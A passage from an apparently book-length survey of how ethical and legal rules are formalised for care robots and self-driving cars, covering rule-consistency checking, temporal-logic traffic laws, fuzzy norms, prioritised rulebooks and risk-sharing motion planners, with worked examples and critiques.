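- For over-restrictiveness, people describe a good outcome, and the solver finds that the rules make it impossible. Suppose a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call. It can then never stay with the user for half an hour.

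R3 was also too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot agree, so humanAssents is false and the robot is not allowed to call promptly for the person who needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues add a measure, userResponsive, and apply the ban only to people who are responsive and do not agree. The robot then needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers.

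Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including ALMI, a dressing robot and a self-driving car that makes way for emergency vehicles. Eight stakeholders, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker needed less than a minute per system, and the stakeholders confirmed these problems:

| Problem | Number confirmed |
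|---|---|
| Rules that conflict whenever they apply | 0 |
| Rules that conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rules | 8 |
| Over-restrictive rule sets (purposes blocked) | 2 |
| Bad outcomes that the rules failed to prevent | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The 20 conflicts were hard to find by hand because each depended on a narrow combination of circumstances. Over half of the problems were gaps, which suggests that careful people are better at avoiding contradictions than at thinking of everything. The stakeholders had written 19 rules for the self-driving car, and they added 20 more to repair the set.

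A solver can find a gap only after someone has described the bad outcome, and it cannot decide whether an outcome is bad. The stakeholders had to discuss, for example, whether it was a problem that patients could disconnect their own health sensors. The study had no comparison group, and its eight stakeholders were also co-authors. Its results therefore show that the tool finds real faults, but not how much it would help an ordinary company.

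### A traffic law in temporal logic

ALMI's stakeholders had to invent their rules. For driving, lawmakers have already written them, and engineers have to translate them without changing what they mean. Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers, "as a rule", to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, write this in a logic that has symbols for time. With shortened names, their formula is:

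G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) → safe_distance )

- G means "at every moment".
- The terms same_lane and in_front are true when another vehicle shares the autonomous car's lane and is ahead of it.
- O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous time step".
- The term cut_in is true while the other vehicle is moving into the car's lane, so cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) picks out the moment when it starts to do so.
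- The term safe_distance is true when the gap between the vehicles is larger than d.

In words, the car must always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, but has three seconds to recover the distance when somebody cuts in. The distance itself is:

d = v² / 2b − v_p² / 2b_p + v · t

Here v is the car's speed, b is the hardest it can brake and t is its reaction time, while v_p and b_p are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The formula takes the car's stopping distance, subtracts the other vehicle's, and adds the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues set b at 10 m/s², b_p at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), d is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, use a reaction time of one second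 instead of 0.3 for the same law, which contains neither number. That change alone would raise d to about 32 metres.

Engineers had to settle other vague expressions in the same way:

| Expression in the German rules | What the engineers substituted |
|---|---|
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | 10 km/h faster (Esterle and colleagues) |
| Dense traffic, in which cars may pass on the right | At least 8 vehicles within 20 metres (Esterle and colleagues) |
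| Driving so slowly, "without good reason", that it impedes traffic | At least 15 m/s (54 km/h) slower than conditions allow, with no slow vehicle ahead (Maierhofer and colleagues) |

Esterle and colleagues took the 10 km/h figure from a court ruling about lorries and applied it to cars because they had no other. They also found a contradiction in the law. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but drivers must let others in by turns where a lane ends, and neither rule is written as an exception to the other.

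Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. An autonomous car records what happened, so it can follow precise rules. But vagueness also lets a court accept reasons that nobody listed in advance. A driver who goes slowly to the next exit on a damaged tyre probably has a good reason, but would still break a formal rule against driving too slowly.

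Precise notation doesn't prevent mistakes either. Maierhofer and colleagues also forbid unnecessary braking, and their printed definition of it has the form "if the car is slowing down, then …". In logic, such a statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so by this definition a car at a steady speed is braking unnecessarily. The mistake is presumably only in the printed formula, since about 95% of recorded vehicles passed the rule. But they give lawyers a plain-language version of each rule to review, and here that version is correct, so the lawyers could approve it without noticing that the formula means something else.

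Another way to catch errors in the formulas is to test them on human drivers. Of more than 2,500 vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, only 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule. Many drivers do break the law, but the formula is also stricter than the regulation, because it requires at every moment what the regulation requires "as a rule". A less strict approach is to measure how far a car falls short of the requirement. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) counts this as an advantage of temporal logic, which can grade compliance as well as flag violations.

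### Fuzzy norms

"Undressed" and "highly distressed" are as vague as "substantially higher". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) handles such terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. In its version of the curtain rule, users score how dressed each type of garment makes them and set a threshold, such as 0.8. A dress scores 1, which is enough by itself, and a T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) together reach 0.9. One sock and a hat total 0.23, so the robot treats the user as undressed.

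For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading can belong partly to one category and partly to the next, so a heart rate may be somewhat "medium" and somewhat "high". A set of rules links combinations of categories to a distress level D of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). The weight w of a rule is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds, and the final score is the weighted average:

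D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the readings fit a rule for medium distress with weight 0.55 and a rule for high distress with weight 0.45. The score is then 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi use the same score in their example and set the threshold at 0.6. The robot would therefore open the curtains on an undressed user, even though "medium" fits these readings slightly better than "high".

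The method has advantages because it lets users define what counts as dressed and doesn't judge distress from a single reading. But curtains are either open or closed, so the method still needs sharp cutoffs, at 0.8 and 0.6. A user loses her privacy when her score rises from 0.60 to 0.61. Someone has to justify those cutoffs. A fever can also raise heart rate and temperature in someone who is calm. Assadi and Inverardi report no trial with users or on a robot.

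### Do rules lose the value behind them?

R3 gives a machine a rule about assent but not the reason assent matters, so the machine goes wrong whenever following the rule doesn't serve that reason. For example, R3 treats an unconscious person's silence the same as a refusal, which a carer would not do. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) observes that what people find obviously reasonable is very difficult to write down as requirements. Calinescu and colleagues themselves quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation.

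Defenders of rules can reply that people keep the reason for each rule even if the machine doesn't store it. The process records the principle and proxy behind each rule, so when a rule gives a bad result, stakeholders can work out what the proxy missed and add an exception. The measure userResponsive came about this way. Calinescu and colleagues also keep the rules separate from the rest of the robot's software, so engineers can revise them without fully retraining the robot. Traffic law develops similarly, as courts decide what a phrase like "substantially higher" means.

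This works for the cases somebody thinks of, but each repair can create new problems. The dressing robot's 31 rules contained 39 defeaters, and each new defeater can clash with the others, so engineers have to recheck the whole set whenever they add one.

The revised R3 still has a gap. ALMI is meant for people with cognitive impairments. Suppose a confused user is awake on the floor and refuses help because she doesn't realise she is hurt. She is responsive and does not agree, so the robot is not allowed to call for help until a minute has passed. After that it is allowed to call, but no rule requires it to do so or even to ask her again. Stakeholders could add a measure for whether the user understands her situation, but the robot would then have to judge something that carers find difficult, and "understands" is no more precise than "highly distressed".

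Calinescu and colleagues would cancel a project if the robot cannot be given a capability its rules require, or if stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, and they count cancellation in these cases as a good outcome. They offer no test for when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient, which they list as an open problem, so for now the people who write the rules have to decide when to stop.

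## What should a machine do when it cannot obey every rule?

Rules that a checker has shown to be consistent can still be impossible to obey together on a real street. If a van blocks the lane, a car has to cross the line, squeeze past or stop. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy dealt with this problem. Their method treats every situation as having a solution. The planner scores every available outcome and takes the least bad one, even if all of them are terrible.

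A rule in this method is a function r that gives each outcome x a number r(x) measuring how badly x violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. Suppose a rule for a 45 km/h limit scored any speeding as 1. A car that briefly had to exceed the limit would not lower its score by slowing down again. If the rule instead counts the seconds spent above the limit, the car slows down as soon as it can. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

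A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the designers may leave them unranked. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if every rule on which x does worse is outranked by a rule on which x does better:

x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

### Four ways past an obstacle

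Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths. Path a ends at the obstacle. Path b squeezes past it inside the lane. Paths c and d cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, but d is longer.

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

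Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance sit between them, with no ranking between the two. This settles most of the comparisons:

- b is better than a. It is longer, but blockage outranks path length, and b does better on blockage.
- c and d are better than a. They do worse on lane keeping and length, but blockage outranks both.
- c is better than d, because they differ only in length.
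- b and c are incomparable. b does worse on clearance, and c does worse on lane keeping. Only blockage outranks either rule, and the two paths tie on it. The same goes for b and d.

The car should therefore take b or c, depending on whether lane keeping outranks clearance. If it does, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues gave both rankings to nuTonomy's planner, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planner kept the car in its lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

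They consider the gap useful because a regulator can set the priorities the public cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. But the car still has to take one path, so whoever ranks the remaining rules decides how much room it gives a person standing beside that vehicle.

### Local additions to a shared base

Engineers can extend a rulebook in three ways without undoing earlier decisions:

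- Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no ranking between them.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Censi and colleagues prove that all three preserve strict preferences. If x was better than y before the change, it still is afterwards, although outcomes that were tied or unranked may now be ranked. Adding a rule anywhere except the bottom can reverse existing preferences.

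They propose a base rulebook that many countries share, and each country adds its own rules, such as which side to drive on. The guarantee limits what the base can contain. Suppose the base ranks avoiding collisions above trip time. The simulated taxi then overtakes the cyclist when the other lane is empty, because that is quicker. If California adds a rule against crossing the solid line and ranks it below trip time, the taxi still overtakes. Ranking the rule above trip time makes the taxi wait, which reverses a preference in the base. A shared base therefore has to leave out trip time and comfort. Each place can then add its traffic law below the safety rules, and manufacturers can add speed and comfort below that.

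NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They keep human safety at the top and consider the order of the other groups open to discussion. They want regulators to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate.

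### Should fault outrank harm?

One of nuTonomy's experiments shows why engineers shouldn't set such priorities alone. A car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The experiment limits braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car needs 12.9 metres to stop and will hit one of them.

If the rulebook treats all collisions alike and scores them by impact speed, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If the rulebook has two collision rules, and avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault takes priority over avoiding crashes that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues note that this order captures the idea of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of when a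 car is to blame.

A machine has good reason to consider fault. The driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, and swerving makes that driver suffer for someone else's mistake. People also seem to consider fault. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) compared a rulebook's rankings with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The rulebook favoured evasive moves such as a lane change, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attributed this to the pedestrians having caused the problem.

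But that scenario concerned how much room to leave. Ranking fault strictly above harm goes much further, because a car would hit a careless pedestrian at 14 m/s to avoid bumping a parked car at 1 m/s. This ranking suits the operator, which pays for the crashes its cars cause, much better than it suits the pedestrian. Bigman and Gray's second survey gives it weak support, since only a narrow majority preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. A more defensible rulebook would put serious injury first and use fault to choose between outcomes that are about equally harmful.

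### Strict priority against weighted sums

The parked car shows a general problem with strict priority. A tiny gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose the rule on how much room to give cyclists outranks trip time. A taxi can wait behind a cyclist and finish its trip in 35 seconds, or pass 1 centimetre closer than the rule allows and finish in 18. Under strict priority it waits, and would still wait if that took an hour.

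A weighted sum avoids this. If each missing centimetre counts as 5 seconds of delay, passing has a penalty of 5 + 18 = 23 and waiting has a penalty of 35, so the taxi passes. But a large enough time saving can then justify any violation. At 5 seconds per centimetre, saving a little over ten minutes would outweigh the entire four feet (122 centimetres) that North Carolina requires on a double yellow line. Somebody also has to choose the weight of 5, which puts a cyclist's space and a passenger's time on a common scale that the cyclist and passenger may not accept.

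Rulebooks can express both approaches, as Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, points out. Weighted sums correspond to giving all the rules equal rank, and strict priority corresponds to ranking every rule above or below every other. Wongpiromsarn also adds a compromise, in which each rule has a threshold and only the excess counts:

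excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 2 centimetres, the taxi's 1-centimetre shortfall counts as zero and it passes. Beyond 2 centimetres, strict priority applies again.

"Risk" appears in the formula because a planner doesn't know what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Some of them may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. The collision rule scores the square of the impact speed, and the probabilities are made up for illustration:

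| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Score if they do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brakes to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Moves over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed does, but the impact would be slower. Slowing is therefore worse on average but better in the worst case, and the collision rule can't rank the two options until somebody chooses a measure of risk.

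The thresholds matter just as much. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep going, since that violates no other rule. If it isn't, the car should stop or move over, depending on whether a metre of lane departure is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn correctly concludes that no option is best under every choice of measure and threshold, but some thresholds are plainly bad. A car that accepted a 0.1% chance every time would hit someone about once per thousand such groups it passed.

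### Running a rulebook in a moving car

A planner can apply strict priority exactly by solving one optimisation problem after another, starting with the highest-priority rule. The controller in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead starts by trying to satisfy every rule and, if that is impossible, relaxes the rules step by step according to their priority. The same procedure can grade a completed test drive. The drive fails if the controller can find a path that violates the rules less, given their priorities, so a car isn't penalised for violations it couldn't avoid.

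Solving several problems many times a second is slow, so engineers often solve a single weighted sum and set the weights far apart, for example at 100, 10 and 1, hoping it will behave like strict priority. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller, built at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. It groups the rules into four tiers, from safety through traffic law and comfort to efficiency, and replans ten times a second. On 150 simulated scenarios from Waymo's data, planning took a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. The controller also records how far it breaks each rule, so an engineer can review its trade-offs afterwards. On average it complied with safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers, but its compliance with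 speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower.

Hajieghrary and colleagues call this a "priority bias" rather than strict priority, because a large enough benefit in a low tier can still outweigh a violation in a high one. The controller also squares each violation, which makes the problem easier to solve but creates another difficulty. Suppose that each metre a taxi takes from a cyclist's clearance saves 10 seconds, and let v be the number of metres taken:

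- With an ordinary penalty, the cost is wv − 10v. If w is above 10, the best choice is v = 0.
- With a squared penalty, the cost is wv² − 10v. The best choice is v = 5/w, which is 10 centimetres when w is 50 and 1 centimetre when w is 500, but never zero.

The same team proved a general version of this in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026). For a simplified class of problems, they also worked out which weights reproduce strict priority. In nine of the eleven types of driving scenario for which they could calibrate weights, these weights were nearly equal across the tiers, far from 100 to 10 to 1. But no single set of weights worked throughout a simulated episode, and a set typically failed by the next moment they sampled. They suggest monitoring the weighted sum and switching to the exact method when it fails, although their monitor catches only some of the failures.

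A planner can also save time by using thresholds, so that it stops reducing the risk of breaking a rule once that risk is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, tested this on a simulated motorway merge with four rules, in descending priority: avoid collisions, avoid forcing the car behind to brake hard, keep a gap of at least three seconds, and avoid uncomfortable manoeuvres. The starting plan made the car behind brake too hard. Within 22 milliseconds, the algorithm found a plan that violated only the comfort rule. That time excludes simulating how other drivers might react. The algorithm used about 370 of these simulations per merge, each covering 200 possible reactions.

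The result also depends on what counts as meeting a rule. The threshold for the three-second rule allowed an average shortfall of up to two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, so a gap of about one second counted as compliance. Anyone reviewing a rulebook has to check the thresholds as well as the order of the rules.

### Finding the conflicts before the car is built

A fixed order of rules may also be wrong in some situations. An ambulance on call, for instance, may have to put progress above staying on the correct side of the road. Chang and colleagues' default order agreed with people's preferences 80.9% of the time, and using a separate order for each scenario raised this to about 85%. They appear to have fitted those separate orders to the same answers they scored them against, which would account for some of the gain. Individual participants agreed with the group's view about 84% of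 the time, so there was little room to improve.

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, want designers to look for such situations in advance. They define a value conflict as a situation in which every available option compromises some relevant value, and propose a five-step search:

1. Developers make rough, deliberately cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value.
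2. They model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the people around it.
3. Software searches the model for situations in which the goals clash.
4. Stakeholders look at these situations, for example as simulations, and say what bothers them.
5. Developers correct the model and repeat the search.

In their example, the search finds overtakes that are legal but still make cyclists uncomfortable. Varying the light and road surface then helps cyclists explain why, and their reasons may include spray or noise as well as distance. Developers can change the car's beliefs (by teaching it to recognise discomfort), its abilities (by disabling close overtakes) or its goals (by giving travel time less importance). Each change can remove the conflict, but it may come back in another form. For example, a car that can't overtake closely may follow the cyclist for minutes, so the search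 also has to cover the modified car.

For conflicts that remain, Rakow and colleagues propose limits on what the car may decide by itself. They build on the operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which an automated car can operate safely. Their "value-aligned" version also specifies which goals the car may trade against each other and when it must ask someone. On a motorway, for example, the car may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic within the driver's limit of 20% extra travel time. On a one-hour trip, it asks the driver once it is 85% confident that the trip will take more than 72 minutes. People who breathe the exhaust have no say in that limit. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article by the same researchers, adds that punctuality may matter more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting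 but not on a leisure trip.

Nobody has yet tested this design proposal on a road, and it leaves open how often a car may neglect a value before the car counts as misaligned. Rakow and colleagues suggest targets, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A car could meet that target by keeping emissions low wherever this takes no extra time, and ignoring them whenever the two goals conflict.

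## How should a machine share out risk among the people around it?

A driverless car's position in the lane, its speed and the gaps it leaves affect who is in danger long before any crash. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. The car has to choose between moving right, which endangers the cyclist, moving left, which endangers its own passengers because the lorry is so much heavier, and staying in the middle.

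Crash dilemmas like the Moral Machine's resemble the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley keeps to its track unless somebody intervenes. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that a car has no such default, because its planner computes every path it might take, including the one straight ahead. They prefer to ask how much risk the car may impose on each person, where risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A dilemma is the extreme case, in which every option carries a high risk. Carmakers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, since people prefer to ride in cars that protect them first.

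### A planner that scores everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner around this idea. It repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories by combining different positions across the road with different target speeds. For each one, it estimates the risk to every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a predicted collision, too risky, and valid.
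3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that isn't empty.
4. The car starts to follow the cheapest trajectory, and the planner begins again.

The risk to a person is R = p · H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 to 1. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where each road user will probably go and how uncertain that is. The planner then works out how likely they are to end up where the car plans to be. The harm to road user A in a collision with B depends on how abruptly A's speed changes:

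Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg taxi at 13 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist at 5 m/s, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. Both are travelling in the same direction, so the square root is the difference in speed, 8 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 × 8, or about 7.5 m/s, and the taxi's by less than 0.5 m/s. The second formula converts this change into the probability of a serious injury. Its constants c come from American crash reports and differ for people inside and outside a vehicle. A trajectory's risk to a person is the highest value of p · H along it.

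"Too risky" in the second step means above a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. If any trajectories stay below R_max, the planner must choose among them, weighing risk against comfort and progress. If none do, it minimises risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car that stays behind cyclists because overtaking would exceed R_max. They compare the threshold to a speed limit, which also implies a view of how much danger is worth accepting for mobility, but they don't propose a value for R_max.

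### Four ways to count risk

The risk part of the cost has four terms:

- **Total risk**, J_B, is the average of everyone's risk: (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n.
- **Equality**, J_E, is the average difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users.
- **The worst-off**, J_M, is the largest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls.
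- **Responsibility**, J_R, is the sum of rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far person i is responsible for the danger.

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The minus sign means that the planner gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves. To see how the first two terms can disagree, suppose a taxi has two trajectories to choose from:

| | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | J_B | J_E | J_B + J_E |
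|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0050 | 0.0080 | 0.0130 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.0010 | 0.0065 |

A planner that considers only total risk chooses A, but one that gives equality the same weight chooses B. Even a small weight on equality is enough, since the planner chooses B whenever w_E is more than a fourteenth of w_B.

Geisslinger argues for combining the terms because each can go wrong by itself:

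| Term used alone | What it chooses | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm (1.0), the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| The worst-off | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

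The last choice is at least defensible, but the second is absurd.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this combination of principles in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that some of the principles are out of context and may directly oppose each other. Opposition is not a flaw in itself, since weights exist to settle it, but a weighted sum can still produce strange results. Suppose a third trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 0.003 and leaves the cyclist's at 0.009. Compared with A, the passenger is worse off and nobody is better off, yet J_B + J_E falls from 0.0130 to 0.0120 because the two risks are closer together. To rule this out, w_E has to be less than half of w_B.

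### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others made by hand to be dangerous. They gave the terms equal weights purely for illustration. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The ethical planner put clearly less risk on others, especially vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle's protection. But vulnerable road users suffered similar harm in the simulated accidents under both planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

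Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights taken from a survey. The table adds up the harm scores from all the accidents:

| Planner | The car | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users (part of "everyone else") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
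| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

This time the ethical planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one. But the difference of 1.91 equals about two of the worst possible injuries in 2,000 scenarios, so a handful of accidents could account for it.

Most of the improvement over the standard planner came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner more than halved the harm to everyone else. Minimising total risk alone did about as well as the full mixture. Using only the equality term protected vulnerable road users best but increased the total, and using only the worst-off term was nearly as bad as ignoring risk. The results therefore give good reason to count everyone's risk, but only weak reason to use this particular mixture.

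The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so another vehicle might slowly drive into the back of it. Because only the car could act to avoid a collision, the researchers left the responsibility term out of the tests. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) planned to test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR.

### Who sets the weights?

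Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to determine the weights, and Geisslinger's survey is a first attempt to measure one. The survey is based on another of Rawls's ideas, that people judge more fairly when they don't know which position they will occupy. Participants answered nine questions about two anonymous people, with no mention of cars or cyclists.

In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Both options have an average risk of 0.24. A is less equal (the two people's risks differ by 0.48, against 0.08 in B), but its worst harm is lower (0.6 against 1.0). Someone who picks A must therefore give more weight to the worst-off than to equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and software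 finds the combination that fits all nine answers best.

The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights reproduced all nine answers, which random clicking would achieve only about 7% of the time, so the three principles seem to describe how these people think about risk. But 80% of participants were men, most were German, and Geisslinger recruited them mainly through social media. They also disagreed widely. Their weights on the worst-off spread over about 85 percentage points, so the average is a compromise that may match few of their views.

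The survey also left out the trade-off between risk and speed. Geisslinger set the weight for this trade-off by experimenting with the standard planner, although the weight determines how much danger a cyclist must accept so that a passenger arrives on time. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports the broader criticism that planners of this kind are not transparent about how designers select principles and resolve conflicts. The Munich code is public, so anyone can look up its weights, but publishing them does not justify them.

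Averaging also has an unintended effect on the trade-off between risk and speed. In trajectory A, the passenger and the cyclist have an average risk of 0.005. If the sensors also pick up eight people on the far pavement who are in no danger, the average drops to 0.001. The cyclist is no safer, but a time saving now needs to be only a fifth as large to outweigh J_B. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users to keep the costs in the same range in every scene. R_max limits the extra risk this allows only if somebody sets it low enough.

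### Should people who break the rules get less protection?

The planner assigns responsibility by working out the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it. The planner always assigns motor vehicles a little responsibility because their mass and speed make them dangerous to others.

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this discount is fair and discourages pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will brake. But it can be large. At r = 0.5, the total-risk term counts a jaywalker's risk of 0.01 as 0.005. The researchers accept that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. The rule also deters only people who know about it, which excludes small children.

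The formula can favour increasing a person's risk, which is worse than discounting it. Suppose, in the version from Geisslinger and colleagues' preprint, that there are two road users, w_B = 1, and one of the users is a cyclist whose r is 0.6. An extra 0.001 of risk to the cyclist adds 0.0005 to the cost through J_B and subtracts 0.0006 through J_R. On these two terms, endangering the cyclist lowers the total cost, although Geisslinger and colleagues say their choice of weight prevents this.

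In a dissertation, Geisslinger recognises the danger and divides J_R by the number of road users, so the same increase adds 0.0005 and subtracts only 0.0003. Even then, the equality term can reverse the result. With the survey weights, raising the probability that the person at least risk is hit lowers the cost if that person is more than about 55% responsible. A lorry driver who runs a red light could be such a person. Using responsibility only as a tie-breaker, as a rulebook can do with fault, would avoid the problem.

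### Bias in the harm model

In the crash reports behind the harm model, impacts on the driver's side appeared worse than the same impacts on the passenger's side, because cars always have a driver but often have no front passenger. A planner that used the raw numbers would be biased toward hitting other cars on the passenger's side. Geisslinger removed this bias by making the model symmetrical.

Age is a harder problem. Following German and EU ethics guidance, the model ignores age and gender, so it predicts the same harm for an 80-year-old pedestrian as for a 20-year-old. But the older person is more likely to be badly injured at the same speed, so a planner that equalises the predicted risks leaves older people with more of the real risk. Correcting for this would protect them better, but the car would have to sort people by age.

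The car also has no data on how many people are in another vehicle. The formulas count road users, so a full bus apparently counts the same as a car with only a driver.

### Risk from the other person's position

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own information. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that other people have different information. A taxi coming up behind a cyclist has a clear view of the bicycle, while the cyclist may not know whether or when the taxi will pass. The planner does account for differences in severity, contrary to their other objection, because its harm formula gives the cyclist a much larger change in speed than the taxi.

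Their own planner calculates two risks for every encounter. One is the risk to the car, given what it knows about the other road user. The other is the risk to that road user, given what they probably know about the car. An "egoistic" setting minimises the first, an "altruistic" setting minimises the second, and a "collective" setting minimises the average:

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

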